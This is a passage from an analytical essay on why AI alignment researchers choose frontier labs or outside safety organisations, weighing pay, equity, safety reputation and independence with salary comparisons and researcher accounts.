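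Mrinank Sharma and Dylan Scandinaro, the two safety staff who publicly left Anthropic in February, did not name the policy as a reason, and neither did Benton in September. But the company's valuation was rising quickly. Unvested shares worth $4 million at the February valuation were worth nearly $10 million by May, so a researcher who objected to the revision had a strong financial reason to stay. Anthropic may also have kept such researchers because no other frontier lab had made firmer promises.

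Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms should have had the opposite effect and attracted researchers. John Jumper and other famous recruits did join in 2026, but they were capability researchers, and the approaching listing was another attraction. The refusal may also not have come only from management. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. If staff help produce the decisions that earn a lab its reputation, its good safety record may result from employing worried researchers as well as attract them.

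The admission of outside assessors is the change most relevant to external testing and the hardest to study. Anthropic's assessors started in October, OpenAI announced its own on 16 November, and Anthropic's shares began trading three days later. Any increase in applications to Anthropic this winter will have at least two possible explanations, the outside testing and the share listing. A better test would be to ask alignment researchers to choose between pairs of job offers that differ in both pay and testing terms. A comparison of real offers, like Stern's, would be better still, because people often overstate how much money they would give up.

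### Researchers who stay and complain

People who dislike an employer's conduct can leave or try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice, and argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could easily leave. Curi's reporting suggests that researchers at the labs have a good deal of voice. She describes a small group of elite researchers, without saying how many, who have repeatedly clashed with their companies over strategy. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep top research talent.

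In her clearest example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a late stage, a California bill requiring independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson credited the changes to what the company sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies instead pointed to the political backlash against AI, which made some regulation look inevitable.

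Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who supported states' right to regulate AI safety, and to groups backing him. Anthropic's employees and executives also gave to Bores's side, while OpenAI's president, Brockman, opposed him. The OpenAI donors evidently cared about safety regulation and disagreed with Brockman about it, yet they kept working for him.

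Staff pressure was most visible in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Even if all 373 safety staff in Olson's count had signed, they would have made up less than a third of the signers. Some of the others do safety work at other companies, such as Summer Yue at Meta, but many must be capability researchers and engineers, so a lab's safety reputation might affect its hiring well beyond alignment teams.

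The petition is weaker evidence of pressure on executives than you might expect from the number of signatures. Amodei signed it, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It asked governments to act and committed no company to anything, so signing required little of employees or their employers. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had left OpenAI during the 2025 recruiting campaign, and he warned of unprecedented risks in a comment beside his signature. So a researcher can hold that view and still work for the lab that made the industry's most famous pay offers.

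OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared, which she reads as a sign that it will tolerate only so much dissent. The people with the most leverage are the scarce specialists whom rivals would pay hundreds of millions to hire, and most of them work on making models more capable. If an alignment researcher threatens to resign, the company may worry mainly about the publicity.

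### Why the pressure may weaken

A lab's safety reputation matters most when the lab has to hire people who care about safety. Suppose a lab needs 100 researchers and 120 candidates are available, of whom 60 don't mind how it handles safety and 60 would refuse to join a careless lab. It has to hire at least 40 people from the second group, so it needs a decent reputation. If AI systems take over 40% of the work, the lab needs only 60 people and could hire them all from the first group.

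Amodei writes in his September essay that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build the next generation of AI. Calvin, in his list of criticisms, cites a figure that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. It is unclear whether alignment research will follow the same course, because someone still has to judge whether an AI's work on its own safety can be trusted. Labs might need fewer alignment researchers to run experiments but depend more on the few senior people who can make that judgment.

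Growth has a similar effect, even without automation. Anthropic's staff has grown many times over since 2023, so most of the "thousands of candidates" Amodei mentions joined after the company had become large, well known and valuable. A practice that decided where its first hundred researchers worked could matter to far fewer of the next thousand. Alignment teams are small enough that a lab can still fill them with people who care about safety, provided it treats those jobs differently from the rest. Anthropic has fixed pay levels and a company-wide culture interview, so it relies mostly on its reputation to draw such people to alignment jobs.

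## Why do some alignment researchers take lower pay outside the labs?

Alignment researchers who work outside the frontier labs mostly give up shares rather than salary. The best-funded American non-profits now advertise salaries close to those at Anthropic and OpenAI, though British government and academic jobs pay far less. People who explain why they chose an outside job usually mention independence or an objection to the race between the companies, but other researchers work outside the labs because they never had an offer from one.

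### What the jobs pay

In April 2026 Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Two months later OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Alignment* at $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity. Neither advertisement gave the size of the equity grant.

METR, the evaluator, has been raising its salaries to keep up. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing offered $250,000 to $450,000 in March 2026. By June it was offering research staff $285,548 to $503,116, about an eighth more, and was open to paying exceptional people well above that (METR, 2026). METR's *Careers* page fairly describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top labs.

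Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems might work against the people who run them, advertises even higher salaries. The careers charity 80,000 Hours lists Redwood's research jobs at $350,000 to $850,000 in *Redwood Research*. Anthropic advertised the same range in February for *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team, Emerging Risks*, a job testing models for new dangers.

The table compares the midpoints of these ranges with the $425,000 midpoint of Anthropic's alignment job. The Transluce figures come from Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, and the Apollo Research figures come from the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board*, a job site. The academic figures come from The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a British research institute. The Turing jobs are not specifically in alignment, but they show what British academic research pays. Pounds are converted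 at $1.33, and the last column includes an assumed $1 million a year in shares for the lab researcher.

| Employer | Advertised salary | Against the lab, salary only | Against the lab, with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $350,000–$850,000 | 41% more | 58% less |
| METR | $285,548–$503,116 | 7% less | 72% less |
| Transluce | $250,000–$500,000 | 12% less | 74% less |
| Apollo Research, San Francisco | $204,000–$385,000 | 31% less | 79% less |
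| UK AI Security Institute, most offers | £65,000–£145,000 | 67% less | 90% less |
| Alan Turing Institute, research associate | £45,505–£51,465 | 85% less | 95% less |

The $1 million figure is a guess. A commenter on Carlsmith's (2025) *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* estimated that Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. If that included $200,000 a year in shares at the September 2025 price, those shares were worth about $1.3 million a year at the listing. If the shares are valued at the original $200,000, the METR job pays 37% less than the lab job, and the Redwood job pays 4% less.

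London salaries are generally lower, which explains some of the gap for the two British institutes. But Apollo offers £136,000 to £258,000 in London for the job it also advertises in San Francisco, and the midpoint of that range is nearly twice the AI Security Institute's. The institute's pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary narrows that difference a little. Someone who chooses the institute over Apollo still gives up a lot of salary, even though neither is a lab.

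### Where fellows end up

These pay gaps represent a sacrifice only for people who could have had the lab job. For people near the start of their careers, the best figures come from the MATS fellowship programme. MATS had trained 446 people over four years when it published *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, which reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded start-ups. This is a recruiting notice and does not divide the 80% between labs and other employers.

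A late-2025 survey of MATS alumni does not establish the split between labs and other organisations either. MATS received 123 replies, mostly from engaged and successful alumni, and analysed 106 of them. The cohort figures add up to 101 people with jobs at AI safety organisations and 86 with jobs at frontier labs, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. MATS also reports in the same analysis that 50% to 80% or more worked at safety non-profits or companies. The categories evidently overlap or contain errors, so the 86 is not a usable count of people at labs.

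The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* is more revealing, though it covers far fewer people (about 18, judging by its percentages). These fellows had stayed on for further research after the main programme. By December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD, 17% had no job and 6% worked at technical safety organisations. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. Data on where they worked would, on its own, have suggested that they preferred independence to money.

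Taking low pay early on can also help researchers' later careers. MATS pays fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $65,000 a year, plus housing and meals. An earlier survey, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found that alumni wrote most often about what the programme had led to, and that several had used it to start research groups, including Apollo, Timaeus and Cadenza Labs. These founders choose their own research agenda, which labs seldom let new recruits do.

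### The case for joining

Joe Carlsmith has written one of the fullest published accounts of moving from a non-profit to a lab. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants for AI safety, where he led a team studying how advanced AI might develop. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, which is fairly direct alignment work.

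Carlsmith thought he was unusually well suited to that job, and it existed only inside a lab. He also wanted to see up close what he had been writing about from a distance, and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. He listed ways labs are well placed to have influence, such as doing alignment research on the newest models, setting industry norms and giving policymakers credible evidence of danger. But he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing these things at a crippling cost to its business.

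He joined Anthropic despite doubts that take up more of the essay than his reasons for joining. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. He considered Anthropic good for the world on balance, but was less sure than he wanted to be. He also agreed that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company.

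Carlsmith is one of the few people to say outright that safety reputation affected his choice. He felt more comfortable at Anthropic than he would have at some competitors because of its attitude to safety and because its values were closer to his own. Anthropic's communications staff saw the post before he published it, but it is so critical of the company that it is hard to read as recruiting material. To protect his independence, he also negotiated terms under which he needs approval only for writing about his work at Anthropic. He would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

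Carlsmith was just as open about money. When a commenter asked why someone who would help shape Claude was willing to own shares in Anthropic, he replied under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He mentioned donations, security, freedom in later career choices, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. People who move to labs rarely admit this much, and his openness makes the rest of his account more believable.

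Even so, we can't tell from his move whether reputation or pay mattered more, because both favoured Anthropic. A commenter guessed his old salary from Open Philanthropy's tax filing, where the fifth-best-paid employee listed earned about $184,000 in 2023. Another pointed out that the filing leaves out many staff. If he earned about that much and Anthropic paid him the $550,000 it reportedly offered others, his pay roughly tripled.

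One reader said Carlsmith's essay fully justified not working at Anthropic but somehow reached the opposite conclusion. Others replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. A third view was that many people who could join Anthropic could do more ambitious good elsewhere, but that outsiders know too little about any one person's options to judge.

### The case for staying out

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, made the opposite case in an October 2026 open letter, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the two usual excuses, that China must not get there first and that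 one's own company is the only one that would behave well.

He admitted that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, and he did not condemn those who stay. But he warned them about motivated reasoning, writing that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. On this account, enjoyable work can bias a researcher's judgement as much as shares can, so a lab employee who gives away all their shares may still be rationalising.

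Bengio is also recruiting, and his letter asks readers to join efforts like LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. If LawZero spent half of that on salaries at the midpoint of METR's pay range, it could employ about 50 researchers for five years, so a shortage of money no longer explains why so few leave the labs for it.

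Carlsmith had answered much of this argument a year earlier. He agreed that the world needs to restrain AI development, but thought a pause is useful mainly because it gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, and someone has to do that research. He also doubted that outsiders are always better placed to push for restraint, since companies can support regulation and share evidence of danger. Bengio would presumably reply that companies have had years to do so. The two disagree mostly about how a company behaves when safety becomes expensive, and a researcher's choice between their views depends on whether the researcher trusts a particular lab's leaders.

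Joe Benton moved to METR because he thinks governments won't restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what they are building. He hopes that showing independent checks are possible will change the companies' incentives. He describes former colleagues who are terrified of the systems they build but feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Jacob Coxon similarly told Time magazine about people who treat the race as inevitable and concentrate on making their own part of it safe.

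Neither man mentions money as a reason his colleagues stay, though colleagues may not have told them. Coxon left the industry rather than moving to a non-profit or a safer lab, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

Access is becoming a weaker reason to join a lab. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes a job investigating incidents from inside frontier labs for up to several weeks at a time, at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. METR expects these investigators to have deep access. Researchers who want to train new models rather than inspect existing ones still gain much more from a lab. MATS gives each fellow a $12,000 computing budget, which pays for small experiments.

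### Going where safety is weakest

Some researchers think someone worried about AI safety does the most good at the lab with the worst safety record. One capable person might change a great deal at a lab where hardly anyone cares about alignment, but would change little at Anthropic, where many people already do.

The argument depends on how much less often the weak lab acts on its safety team's advice. Suppose the good a safety team does grows with the logarithm of its size. By Olson's count, OpenAI has about 200 safety staff and xAI has two or three. A fourth person at xAI would add ln(4/3), or 0.29, and a 201st at OpenAI would add 0.005, so the newcomer would do about 58 times as much good at xAI. If xAI acted on its safety team's advice only a tenth as often as OpenAI, the newcomer would still do nearly six times as much good there. The advantage would vanish if xAI acted on that advice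 less than about a 58th as often, which is plausible at a company that sees little use for a safety team.

Carlsmith knows safety-focused people at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he thinks they are right to be there. But he also gives the main objection to working there, that a new employee usually strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. A safety researcher who makes a careless lab's models more reliable may mostly help it sell them.

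Few people seem to act on the argument. Dylan Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI fits it, and Summer Yue's work at Meta may too, but none of the 20 moves in the table of departures led to Meta or xAI. A lab with a poor record can therefore expect the argument to attract a few determined recruits, but probably not enough to staff a team.

### Moves in both directions

The labs pay more, yet people move both into and out of them. In 2025, three researchers who had worked on the same questions left the same team for different places. Carlsmith went to Anthropic, Tom Davidson to Forethought, a research group, and Lukas Finnveden to Redwood. It isn't public whether Davidson or Finnveden had lab offers, but the three probably chose differently more because of the particular work on offer than because of how worried each was about AI.

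Under the logarithmic rule, a researcher with $1 million in savings loses about 0.55 in utility in a year by taking METR's midpoint salary instead of the lab's salary and $1 million in shares. That is nearly three times the 0.2 used in the earlier examples for working at a trusted lab. For someone with $40 million, the loss is 0.025. If the lab paid no shares, the researcher with $1 million would lose 0.02. A wealthy employee who leaves a lab for an evaluator may therefore care no more about independence than a new graduate who turns the evaluator down.

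A researcher with rare skills may reasonably think that working at METR does more good than staying at Anthropic and donating enough to pay for a colleague at METR, because the donation works only if METR can find that colleague. Anthropic's donation matching does give people a reason to stay. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an employee wrote that the company matches gifts of up to half of early employees' equity three to one, and gifts of up to a quarter of later employees' equity one to one. A later recruit with $1 million a year in shares could give $250,000, which the match would raise to $500,000, enough for a METR researcher's salary.

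METR raised its salary range by an eighth within a few months, which suggests that money matters even to people who want jobs outside the labs. The increase may partly reflect competition for engineers with no particular interest in safety, but the range covers researchers too. Korbak and Balesni, the alignment researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, had moved there from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, the two lowest-paying safety employers in the table. They may have moved for the models and computing power, but the higher pay may also have attracted them.

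The best evidence would come from researchers with modest savings who had offers from a lab and an outside employer at the same time. METR, Redwood and the labs must each know of some, because candidates often mention rival offers when they accept or decline. None of these organizations has published how many chose a lab and how many chose an outside employer.
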